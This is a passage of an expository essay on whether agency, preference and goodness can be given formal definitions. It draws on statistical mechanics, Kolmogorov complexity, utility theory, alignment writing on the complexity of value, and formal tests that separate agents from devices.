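# Can agency, preference and goodness be given simple formal definitions?

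## What a formal definition is and what it must achieve here

A formal definition uses mathematics or computer code to state what a term means, precisely enough to settle every case without further human judgement. Physicists have formal definitions of entropy, temperature and many other quantities, and many of these definitions fit on one line. Ethics, economics and the study of minds rely just as heavily on the words "agent" (roughly, a system whose goals explain what it does), "preference" and "good". Economists and philosophers have built exact theories of how preferences relate to one another, but those theories assume someone who already has preferences. No definition that starts from matter alone is generally accepted.

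Starting from matter means starting from a record of what every particle in a world does. The record doesn't label any region as a person or any event as a choice. If somebody adds those labels by hand, they have done the hardest part of the work before using the definition.

### Temperature, a definition that works

"Hot" was an everyday word long before anyone knew about atoms. The modern definition of temperature is

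1/T = dS/dE

where T is the temperature of a body, E is its energy, S is its entropy, and dS/dE is the rate at which entropy rises as energy goes in. Entropy has its own definition, S = k ln Ω. Here Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements of the body that have energy E, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.381 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A body is cold, on this definition, when a little extra energy greatly multiplies the number of ways its particles could be arranged.

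The Cambridge lecture notes *The Fundamentals of Statistical Mechanics* connect this definition to things like hot stoves by considering what happens when two bodies touch. In a small example, two bodies each have 100 particles, and each particle is in either a low state or a high state with one more unit of energy. If the first body has 10 particles in the high state, adding a unit of energy multiplies its number of possible arrangements by about 8.2. If the second has 30, adding a unit multiplies its number by only about 2.3, so the second body has the higher temperature. When the two are in contact, moving a unit of energy from the warm body to the cold one multiplies the number of arrangements of the pair by about 3.5, while moving a unit the other way reduces it to a quarter. All arrangements of an isolated system in equilibrium are equally likely, so energy tends to go from warm to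 cold. With 10²³ particles, the tendency is so strong that nobody will ever see an exception. When the two temperatures are equal, nothing noticeable happens, as people expect of two equally hot things.

The definition does contain some choices. Energy levels lie so close together that physicists count the states in a thin slice of energies, and they have to choose how thick the slice is. This choice has a negligible effect on the entropy. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that three ways of counting give entropies that differ by an amount of order ln N, where N is the number of particles, while the entropy itself grows in proportion to N. For 10²³ particles, the difference is around 50 in a number with more than twenty digits.

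Two more features of the temperature example matter for agents and goodness. First, a large-scale concept can have an exact definition in terms of small-scale things. Temperature does, even though it is not a fundamental property of matter (a single electron has none). Second, a definition can give surprising answers in cases that the ordinary use of "hot" doesn't settle. When more than half of the 100 particles are in the high state, adding energy *reduces* the number of arrangements, so T is negative. A body in this state is hotter than any body at a positive temperature, because it gives up energy to it.

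### Description length and the simplicity prior

"One line" is a loose measure of brevity. The formula for temperature looks short to a reader who already knows calculus, energy and how to count states. A stricter measure is description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) defines K(x), for a string of symbols x, as the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on some fixed general-purpose computer. A million ones in a row have a very small K, since a tiny program prints them. The shortest program that prints a record of a million coin flips is almost certainly about as long as the record itself. Laws, hypotheses and definitions also have a K, because they can be written as strings.

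The number depends on the programming language, but only within limits. A program written in language B will run in language A if you put an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of it. If the interpreter takes c bits, the shortest description of any string is at most c bits longer in A than in B, and a similar constant applies in the other direction. Hutter concludes from this "invariance theorem" that the measure is nearly independent of the machine.

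Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that it matters whether we choose the languages or the string first. If we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer strings, the constant becomes negligible. But if we fix a string before choosing the languages, the gap can be any size, because for any string somebody can design a language with a one-symbol command that prints it.

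A definition of "agent" is a particular string, and its length means little until someone specifies the language. A designer who chose the language after seeing the definition could make the definition as short as she liked. If the language isn't tailored to a definition, though, large differences in length still matter. For example, if the interpreters between two languages take 10,000 bits each, switching languages can change the difference in length between two definitions by at most 20,000 bits. That could reverse a lead of 50 bits but not a lead of a million.

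No program computes K for every string. A program that outputs a string shows that K is at most the program's length, but no general method shows that nothing shorter would work, because some shorter programs run forever and there is no sure way to tell which. Finding a short definition therefore proves that one exists, but failing to find one after years of looking is only evidence that none does.

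A prior is the probability that a hypothesis gets before any evidence comes in. The simplicity prior gives a hypothesis K bits long a weight of 2^(−K). Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's probability. The full version, due to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, adds up these weights over all the programs that give the same output, but the shortest programs dominate the sum. The prior matters most when several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well.

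It also inherits the dependence on language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, imagines someone who has seen ten zeros and is predicting the next digit. In Python, a program for endless zeros is shorter than a program for ten zeros followed by endless ones, so the prior favours another zero. In a language with different basic operations, the second program is shorter, so the prior favours a one. Defenders reply that the disagreement fades as data accumulate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that prior knowledge reduces the problem further. Neth answers that this convergence holds for the ideal prior, which is uncomputable, but not always for its computable approximations. The defenders' reply also assumes that more data will come. When two hypotheses agree about everything anyone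 will ever observe, more data cannot help, and the choice of language determines which one the prior favours.

### Utility functions and their scale

The usual mathematical form for preferences is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* explains that a person's preferences can be represented this way only if they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who cannot rank the loss of the pyramids of Giza against the extinction of the giant panda has incomplete preferences.

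A ranking determines only the order of the numbers that represent it. If Ana prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 900, 2 and 1. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how *much* a person prefers one thing to another. If Ana's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always picks the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

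Suppose Ana is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of staying at home. If home gets the number 0 and the sea gets 1, the mountains must get 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. With home at 20 and the sea at 120, the mountains get 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 20 = 90, and the numbers imply the same choices among gambles on these three outcomes. In general, if u represents her preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b. Her choices determine only that the number for the mountains lies 70% of the way from the number for home to the number for the sea.

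For one person this is as harmless as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it matters when comparing two people. If Ben's utility for a sandwich is 5 and Ana's for the sea is 1, it does not follow that Ben would gain more, because multiplying all of Ana's utilities by 100 reverses the comparison without changing anything she does. Physicists can compare the temperatures of two bodies by putting them in contact and observing which way energy flows, but Ana's and Ben's separate choices provide no similar test. An interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one being gains more than another loses, therefore needs something beyond those choices.

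### Four tests

Temperature suggests four tests for a proposed definition of agent, preference or goodness.

A formal definition should fit the clear cases. A definition of "agent" that leaves out dogs or lets in gravel has failed, however exact it is. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, by the physicist Tegmark (2014), lists several quantities that look rigorously definable in terms of particles. One is entropy, which Tegmark rejects as a goal because, without gravity, maximum entropy is a uniform universe where nothing changes. In unclear cases a definition has more freedom. For example, the formal definition of temperature allows negative values.

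A formal definition should use no undefined high-level word. Logicians have offered definitions of "good" that fail this requirement. In one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to a work of 1919, a state of affairs is good if it is better than its negation. In another, by Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa, it is good if it is better than some indifferent state, meaning one that is neither better nor worse than its negation. Both definitions are exact and very short, though they do not always agree. Both also take "better" as given, so they leave most of the question unanswered.

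A definition's verdicts should not depend on an arbitrary choice by the observer. Changing from joules to calories changes no verdict, and the effect of the energy slice's thickness vanishes, so those choices are harmless. But the choice of programming language is a problem if it determines which of two systems counts as an agent.

The definition should also be short when written in a language chosen beforehand. Unlike the other three demands, this one is practical, since a long definition can still be correct. But a long definition is harder to find and check, and it leaves more room for someone's particular opinions to enter as extra clauses. The demands also conflict with one another. If a definition gets a case wrong, we can always add an exception, but each exception makes the definition longer. A sharp cut-off removes doubt but requires an arbitrary number.

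### Long, vague or indefinable

People who say that goodness "can't be defined" may have any of three claims in mind, and these need different evidence.

One is that the definition would be long. A record of a million coin flips is long but not vague, because any string either matches it or doesn't.

Another is that the concept is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases which no amount of information settles. Philosophers illustrate this with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can say which cup is the first sweet one. A formal stand-in for "sweet" is easy to write, such as "at least 300 grains", but the number is arbitrary. The same cups are a problem for ordinary utility functions, which require indifference to be transitive. A drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between any two neighbouring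 cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Theorists solve this exactly by counting a preference only where the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold, the smallest difference that the drinker can notice. A vague concept can therefore be treated mathematically, but this often requires a number that somebody has to choose or measure.

The remaining claim is that no definition is possible at any length, as the philosopher G. E. Moore argued about "good". Establishing this takes an argument about the concept itself. Failed attempts are not enough, because the right definition may be longer than any that has been tried, which is also why K was hard to pin down. The lack of a program that computes the answer is not enough either, since K has an exact mathematical definition even though no program computes it.

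### The order of the task

Suppose someone has the unlabelled record of a world and wants a procedure for judging how good that world is. The procedure first has to find the agents by identifying which clumps of matter pursue goals and where each one begins and ends. Then it has to work out what each agent prefers, presumably from what it does and what it would do in other circumstances. It has to weigh the agents, because a human, a mouse and a chess program may not count equally and because their utility scales have no common unit. It also has to combine the weighted preferences into one ranking of outcomes. Some proposals from game theory weigh and combine preferences in a single step, but they still require the agents and their preferences as inputs.

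A mistake in one definition carries over to the definitions that depend on it. If thermostats count as agents, their preference for rooms at 20 degrees enters the total used to define goodness, and enough thermostats could outweigh many human interests.

A formal definition must work without further human judgement, but people still have to judge whether its results are right. They can only do this by checking them against cases they are already sure of, as physicists checked their definition of temperature against what everybody knew about hot and cold. A definition of goodness, for example, should rank a world of unrelieved misery below one in which the same people flourish. If it ranks the miserable world higher, one of the earlier steps has gone wrong, and the next job is to find out which.

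## Why agent, preference and goodness are said to be harder to define than physical quantities

For more than two thousand years, philosophers have tried to define "good" exactly, with much less success than physicists have had in defining temperature. One explanation is that evaluative words have no exact meaning outside familiar situations. Another is that goodness has a correct definition, but a very long one. The people who developed these explanations in most detail wanted to know what goal they could safely give to a very powerful machine.

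### Ranking every arrangement of particles

Tegmark starts from the physicist's assumption that everything is an arrangement of elementary particles, so a fully defined goal for the whole future must specify which arrangements are better than others. An ordinary goal such as "win this game of chess" is clear without such a ranking because the game ends and only the board matters. But the universe may have no well-defined last moment, and a perfect arrangement reached earlier would soon change into something else.

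A function that measures goodness would also have to cover more than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) of possible arrangements. Nearly all of them contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has experience that would help judge them.

A definition can cover this enormous number of cases and still be short, because a rule doesn't have to list the cases it covers. The formula for entropy also covers a huge number of cases, and it fits on one line. Checking the rule is difficult because two candidate definitions could agree about every life anyone has ever lived and still disagree about a galaxy full of identical contented minds. More experience of ordinary life would not help us choose between them.

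Better knowledge can also make a goal meaningless. Tegmark imagines a machine with the goal of maximising the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It first tries to increase compassion and church attendance, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans and discovers that souls do not exist. Its goal then gives it no reason to choose one action over another. Tegmark suspects that the goal "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could turn out the same way.

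Many eighteenth-century scientists believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric. When physicists gave up that idea, a goal of maximising caloric would similarly have become undefined. The word "hot" kept its meaning, because people could still tell hot stoves from cold ones and the new theory explained the difference. So Tegmark's example shows that a goal can turn out to be undefined, but it doesn't show that goodness is more like souls than like heat.

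### Words that evolution shaped

Tegmark argues that humans have preferences only because evolution favoured ancestors who had them, and that the words "delicious", "beautiful", "meaningful" and "good" trace back to that process. Our brains follow rough rules that worked well enough in the ancestral habitat but often fail elsewhere, rather than calculating how many children each action will produce. For example, a taste for sweet things once helped people avoid starving, but now it also draws them to diet soda, which has almost no calories. Tegmark concludes that words with this origin may not have rigorous definitions.

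But "hot" has an evolutionary origin too. The sensation comes from nerves that help animals avoid burns and frostbite, and it is unreliable. A metal railing, for example, feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster. Physicists still found a simple quantity, temperature, that the sensation roughly tracks, so an evolutionary origin can't by itself show that a word has no exact meaning. There is still reason to doubt that an equally simple quantity lies behind "good", since people's attachments to food, friends, fairness and their own children may have evolved for largely separate reasons.

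### The quantities that physicists can define

Besides entropy, Tegmark considers several other quantities that physicists could define. One is the fraction of all matter that takes the form of some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. Another is "causal entropy", which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as a measure of how many future possibilities a system keeps open. A third is the computing capacity of the universe. A fourth is integrated information, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies with the amount of consciousness.

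Tegmark considers a handful of quantities that could serve as a goal and finds none that is both definable and desirable. Consciousness comes closest, because a universe without it would seem to have no meaning. But maximising consciousness could favour 10 billion people in unbearable suffering over 9 billion happy ones. Maximising the other quantities would not specially protect humans, who are a historical accident and not the optimal solution to any known physics problem. Because he considers only a few candidates, a better one may exist.

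Even entropy, the best-established quantity in the survey, depends on a choice of coarse-graining, which means treating many microscopic arrangements as the same because they look alike at some larger scale. In S = k ln Ω, Ω is the number of arrangements in one such group, so someone has to decide how to form the groups before calculating S.

Suppose a body has 100 particles, 10 of them in the high-energy state. If we describe the body only by its total energy, about 1.7 × 10¹³ arrangements fit the description, and the entropy is 30.5k. If we also record the energy in each half and find five high-energy particles on each side, about 4.5 × 10¹² arrangements fit, and the entropy is 29.1k. If we record the state of every particle, only one arrangement fits, and the entropy is zero.

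The definition of entropy also involves a choice, of how to group microscopic states, so it would be unfair to reject a definition of goodness merely because it involves one. Like the thickness of the energy slice, the choice of grouping matters little in physics, because any grouping based on ordinary measurements gives nearly the same entropy for a kettle of water. But people who rank lives by how pleasant, how free or how virtuous they are often disagree about which life is better. The definition of entropy is short whether or not it contains a choice.

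Recent work has tried to extend physical definitions to minds. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system produces per unit of information it irreversibly processes. Fagan measures this work by comparing what happens around the system with what would have happened if the system had been passive, so an avalanche that would have happened anyway does not count as a rock's work. Fagan also proposes to locate an agent's boundary by finding the smallest one that maximises this efficiency and a related one.

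That would be an advance on drawing the boundary by hand, though the results still depend on the scale of description. But to get from "work" to "goal-directed work", the formula applies a mathematical operator that keeps only the effects relevant to the goal, and it takes this operator, and therefore the goal, as given. Fagan's quantity could measure how efficiently a system pursues a known goal, but it could not identify the goal or show whether it was a good one.

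### The complexity of value

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that any exact definition of goodness must be long, a thesis known as the complexity of value. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, states the thesis in terms of description length. A description of what an AI should want, complete enough that the AI never had to consult humans again, would need a large amount of information, more than a page of computer code could hold.

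One reason is that people value many different things for their own sake. The philosopher William Frankena's long list includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It is hard to shorten the list by treating some items as means to others. For example, if happiness were all that mattered and freedom were only a means to it, the best plan for someone with enough power would be to produce a vast number of brains and set each to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Most people recoil from this, which suggests that they also value freedom for its own sake.

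Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning, which seems to have a simple core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Humans evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same core later let them discover general relativity. If goodness had a core like this, a mind that made good choices in familiar cases would tend to make them in strange ones. The thesis is that goodness has no such core, so a mind can handle many moral problems well and still fail at the next one.

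Another argument is that very few strings can be compressed much. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes (a byte is eight bits) but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one in 10²³ of these strings has a description even ten bytes shorter than itself. Arbital uses a far more cautious figure, one in 1,024, to argue that we should expect any attempt to reduce values to one elegant principle to fail. But this would follow only if human values resembled a random string. Tables of planetary positions are also long, and Newton's laws compress them enormously. How far values can be compressed depends on how many separate accidents of history they preserve, which we can't learn by counting strings.

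The thesis also needs a limit on computing power. Arbital describes a hypothetical, very small program that re-runs whole evolutionary histories, creates a hundred billion intelligent species and picks out one similar to humanity. Picking one species out of a hundred billion takes only 37 bits, and Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by that measure human values might have a short description. But nobody could run the program, and running it would mean creating and discarding billions of populations of thinking beings. The defensible claim is that human values have no short description that anyone could use.

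Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile, meaning that a definition missing a small part may be worthless. His essay *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has every human value except the dislike of boredom, and so replays one perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feelings of discovery and love but not about real discoveries or lovers. A third has every value except concern for conscious experience, so it makes discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

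The post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* accepts that a definition of human values would be long but doubts that every part is equally vital. Yudkowsky has compared values to a phone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't reach someone 90% similar to your friend. The post replies that knowing how to care for people is more like knowing medicine. A doctor who believes that strychnine cures colds is deadly, but most of a medical textbook concerns things that matter much less. Yudkowsky's three examples are compatible with this view. Each removes something basic, so they show that some omissions would be disastrous, but not how many.

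### Why goodness feels simple

Goodness seems like a single plain property even if its definition is very long. Yudkowsky explains this by saying that people are aware of their brain's judgment but not of the computation behind it. When people imagine a universe full of tiny programs that each register maximum "pleasure", they see at once that something has gone wrong. This feels like noticing a simple fact, such as that a ball is red, so they expect that a few examples would teach anyone the difference between good and bad happiness.

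Recognising a cat in a photograph feels easy, but Arbital treats writing the rule by hand as hopeless. The ease of a judgement is therefore poor evidence that a short rule lies behind it. It is not evidence of a long rule either, because people are also unaware of how their brains judge things to be "hot" or "heavy", and both concepts led physicists to short definitions.

### Utilitarianism looks short

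The obvious counterexample to the complexity of value is utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most happiness in total. It takes one line:

G = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt

Here hᵢ(t) is how happy being i is at time t. The integral adds up that being's happiness over its life, and the sum runs over all beings.

This objection is about length. The formula is short only because it leaves "being" and "happy" undefined. Arbital gives the example of someone trying to define worthwhile happiness for an AI. The AI first proposes a universe of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. If the one giving the definition objects that relationships should be real, they must then explain what makes a relationship good. Each explanation adds information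 that the earlier ones did not contain.

A committed utilitarian can stop this process early by saying that the person in the simulation really is as well off as anyone else, and that the contrary intuition is a prejudice. Her definition of goodness would then be short if pleasure and pain had a short definition in terms of matter. No such definition is generally accepted, though nobody has shown that one can't exist. Her definition would also conflict with a judgement that many people hold firmly. The claim that value is complex is thus partly a claim about how many such judgements a definition has to respect.

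### Starting from a model of the world

A definition of "good" in terms of particles would have to explain what a person is before it could mention anyone's welfare. If a good model of the world already contained people, pains and promises, what remained to be written might be much shorter. In symbols,

K(g) ≤ K(m) + K(g | m) + c

where g is the definition of goodness, m is the model of the world, K(g | m) is the length of the shortest program that produces g when it has m as an input, and c is a small constant. The total could be large while K(g | m) was small. The catch is that nobody may label the people in the model by hand, so a procedure would have to find them.

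The alignment researcher John Wentworth is looking for simple formal definitions of concepts like these. In AXRP's *15 – Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he explains the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind would arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, and that humans mostly use these concepts already. Such concepts summarise whatever information about one part of the world matters far away. A water bottle contains roughly 10²⁴ particles, but little more than its position and orientation, which six numbers can describe, makes a difference to someone across the room. Wentworth has proved a "telephone theorem" for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. According to the theorem, only information that is passed along almost perfectly still matters over long distances, because noise wipes out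 the rest.

As everyday evidence for natural concepts, Wentworth points out that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A learner that considered every possible way of sorting images would need roughly 2^1,000,000 examples, so babies must start with a strong bias towards certain concepts. He thinks agency is also a natural concept, "squarely on the clean side" along with force and pressure. People care about trees and windows rather than fluctuations in quantum fields, so a theory of abstraction would greatly reduce the number of goals to consider.

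If the hypothesis is right, it would make definitions shorter as well as easier to find, because a short general procedure would replace many separate definitions. But it helps more with "agent" than with "good". Two people can share exactly the same concept of a tree and disagree about whether to cut it down. A vocabulary of natural concepts doesn't specify how much each thing matters, which is the part that makes Frankena's list long. The mathematics is also incomplete. At the time of the interview, Wentworth's theorems were about information at a distance, and he had only begun to apply them to agents.

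### How much the genome could hold

The size of the genome roughly limits how much information the inborn part of human values can contain. Dynomight gives the figures in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025). One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair has four possibilities and so takes two bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Each person's second copy is almost identical and adds little.

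Much of this DNA may do nothing useful. In *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, Ponting (2023) reports that a comparison of 240 mammal species found at least 332 million bases of the human genome that natural selection has preserved, which is 83 megabytes at two bits per base. This is an estimate and not a strict limit, since the method can miss DNA that matters only in humans or their close relatives. Yudkowsky earlier argued, in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that mutation would prevent evolution from maintaining more than 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA. He later acknowledged that a simulation had cast doubt on this figure, and Ponting's is more than three times as high.

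At 3,000 characters a page, 83 megabytes would fill about 28,000 pages. Most of it presumably concerns livers, bones and basic cell functions, so the inborn part of human values could be far shorter. This objection only puts an upper limit on how complex values can be, which is compatible with Arbital's claim that they don't fit on one page.

The ceiling also leaves out the cell and the laws of chemistry, without which DNA does nothing, although the chemistry is the same in every species. Experience is a bigger omission. *Lost in translation* puts the information in a brain's synapses at about 10¹⁴ bits, counting only one bit per synapse. That is some 16,000 times what the genome can hold, so the genome cannot specify the connections one by one.

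In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) argues that the genome contains compressed rules for wiring the brain. These rules can produce quite specific behaviour. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. In other cases evolution provides only a framework. Rat pups form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but what goes on the map depends on where they live.

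Human values probably have both inborn and learned parts. The post *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes could build a detector for cute faces, because the nerves from the eye are in predictable places. They could not as easily attach a feeling to the belief that someone has higher status, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it somewhere different. On this view, the inborn part is fairly simple, and values form as people learn. A full description of an adult's values would then have to include whatever parts of her upbringing, language and culture shaped them, and nobody knows how much information that is.

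A definition might also have to be in a form that a realistic reader could use. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* roughly estimates that a moderately superhuman machine would need between 10⁸ and 10¹² bytes of information to treat people acceptably. The low end corresponds to what a competent parent or zookeeper has learned, and the high end to a hundred thick, well-illustrated textbooks on each of a hundred subjects. A machine that already had a copy of the internet would need much less extra information, which is one reason some researchers prefer learned values to written ones.

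### Slow discovery

Physical concepts also took a long time to define. People were measuring temperature with thermometers in the seventeenth century, but Rudolf Clausius named entropy only in 1865, and Ludwig Boltzmann connected it to counting arrangements in the 1870s. Someone in 1800 could have concluded from two centuries of failure that heat was indefinable. Wentworth says on AXRP that Newton had to work out force, mass and acceleration together, because the relationship between them showed that he had the right concepts. He adds that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, spent about ten years on a handful of ideas. Wentworth expects that researchers will also have to define agency, intelligence and optimisation together.

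These examples only concern how hard definitions are to discover. They make the long search for a definition of "agent" or "good" look less discouraging, but success in defining heat doesn't show that goodness has a short definition. People have worked on ethics for longer than it took to develop thermodynamics, though for most of that time nobody had a precise notion of a program, or of a shortest program.

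Some mathematicians and philosophers are optimistic about describing goodness mathematically. In *Dialogue on a mathematical approach to the good*, Skowron, Spivak and Corfield (2023) revive Plato's idea that goodness has a mathematical structure. Skowron and Spivak suggest that it lies in how things fit together, as scents do in a well-made bouquet, and that category theory, the mathematics of composition, could describe it. Corfield would start from research on human well-being, some of which already uses mathematical models of the brain. The three have proposed a research programme, but not yet a formula that anyone could test on a particular case.

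## Telling agents from non-agents

Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its chips, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and look for its best move. The easier method uses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The other uses the physical stance, in which we make the prediction from the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup.

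If an agent is a system for which the intentional stance works better, then we might be able to calculate agency. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to do this, starting from three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's parabolic path, while saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

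The third is a game-playing computer, which Orseau and colleagues illustrate with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by only reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. But a direct description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

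Suppose an observer has already singled out a system and records one input and one output at each time step. Call the whole record of inputs x and the whole record of outputs y. A device is a rule d that gives the probability of each output directly from the history so far. An agent is a utility function u together with a policy that mostly picks whatever output best serves u. The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is the right one, so she averages over many of each:

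M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u · π_u(y | x)

The prior weights w_d and w_u add up to 1 in each sum, and π_u is the policy of a roughly rational pursuer of u. So M_d is the probability of the recorded outputs if the system is some device or other, and M_g is their probability if it pursues some goal or other. If both possibilities start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

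The averaging penalises flexible explanations. For almost any record, a very large set of rules will contain one that fits, but each rule has only a tiny weight.

Agents make mistakes, so π_u picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. Suppose a system can move in four directions and has exactly one best move at each of 20 steps. If it always makes the best move, its moves get a probability of 1/21. If it makes the best move only 15 times, the probability drops to about 1 in 79 million, which is still about 14,000 times the probability of the same moves under pure chance.

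Orseau and colleagues tried the method in a gridworld, a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The system is a triangle that can move up, down, left or right, and each allowed goal is to reach one particular balloon. A device's move can depend only on its last move and on what is in the cell ahead, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The observer learns the rule as she watches. When a situation first comes up, she gives each direction a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, she gives left 2/5 the next time that situation comes up, and 3/6 the time after if it goes left again.

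The results below are negative log likelihoods, −ln M_d and −ln M_g. Lower is better, and a difference of n between the two corresponds to odds of eⁿ to 1.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 300 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
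| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for device |

The trip to the blue balloon was roundabout, taking 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It is still stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The device description fit this behaviour better than the agent description (20.09 against 45.55, where lower is better), although an observer might say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls".

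The random run shows a limit of the method. Giving each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either mixture. The calculation still favours "device", because it only compares the two kinds of explanation and doesn't check whether either is any good.

### When the observer changes her models

In one run, the triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course for the green one. The device mixture scores 64.5. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.1, and the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device. If she allows agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent mixture scores 30.3, and the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that it is an agent.

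The triangle made the same moves in both calculations, so the judgment depends on which hypotheses the observer thought of. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition relative and the resulting probability subjective.

This dependence may not be very serious. A doctor who has never heard of malaria will also misdiagnose it, and nobody concludes that malaria is subjective. An observer who considered both kinds of agent would have found that the switching kind fits far better. This suggests considering every possible device and goal, but doing so creates a new problem.

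### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study what happens when every goal is allowed. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's complete policy, including what it would do after inputs it never receives. She looks for an environment with a goal, which is an imagined world where an event called "success" can happen. The system's policy must give the highest possible probability that success happens at least once in that world. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one. It represents what the system "believes" as well as what it "wants".

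Their theorem is that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is *uniquely* optimal for some environment with a goal. One half of the proof uses the fact that a random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it is optimal too, so the mixture can't be the only optimal policy. The other half takes any deterministic policy and constructs an environment in which a single departure from it makes success permanently impossible, so that policy is the only optimal one.

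A rock therefore has a goal that explains its behaviour perfectly, which is to behave exactly like that rock. A goal can also explain a random system's behaviour, because if the goal is impossible to achieve whatever the system does, every policy is optimal, including random ones.

McGregor and colleagues describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem". Every system's behaviour is optimal for some goal, so checking for such a goal can't tell us which systems are agents. More data wouldn't help, because the theorist already knows everything the system would ever do. In the more technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say this calls into question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, and they name the approach of Orseau and colleagues as an example of an attempt to do so.

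As an exception, a random policy can be uniquely optimal among the policies available to a system with limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always exits, he takes the first one, and if he never exits, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best that anyone without memory can do. This exception covers cases like the driver's, but the rock still counts as having a goal.

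### Ranking the goals

A natural objection is that "behave exactly like this rock" is a bad explanation because the goal contains a complete copy of the rock's behaviour. McGregor and colleagues agree that such goals will rarely be useful, and say their framework has no way to rank one goal above another. The simplicity prior ranks goals by giving each a weight of 2^(−length). A goal written to fit a particular behaviour is about as long as the direct rule for that behaviour, so it doesn't shorten the description, while "win at Go" seems much shorter than the numbers in AlphaGo's network.

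The trouble is that a general programming language can also express planning. "Work out the best move for goal u and make it" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device. Its program is longer than the description of u by only c bits, the length of a general-purpose planner. Every agent therefore has a twin among the devices, and

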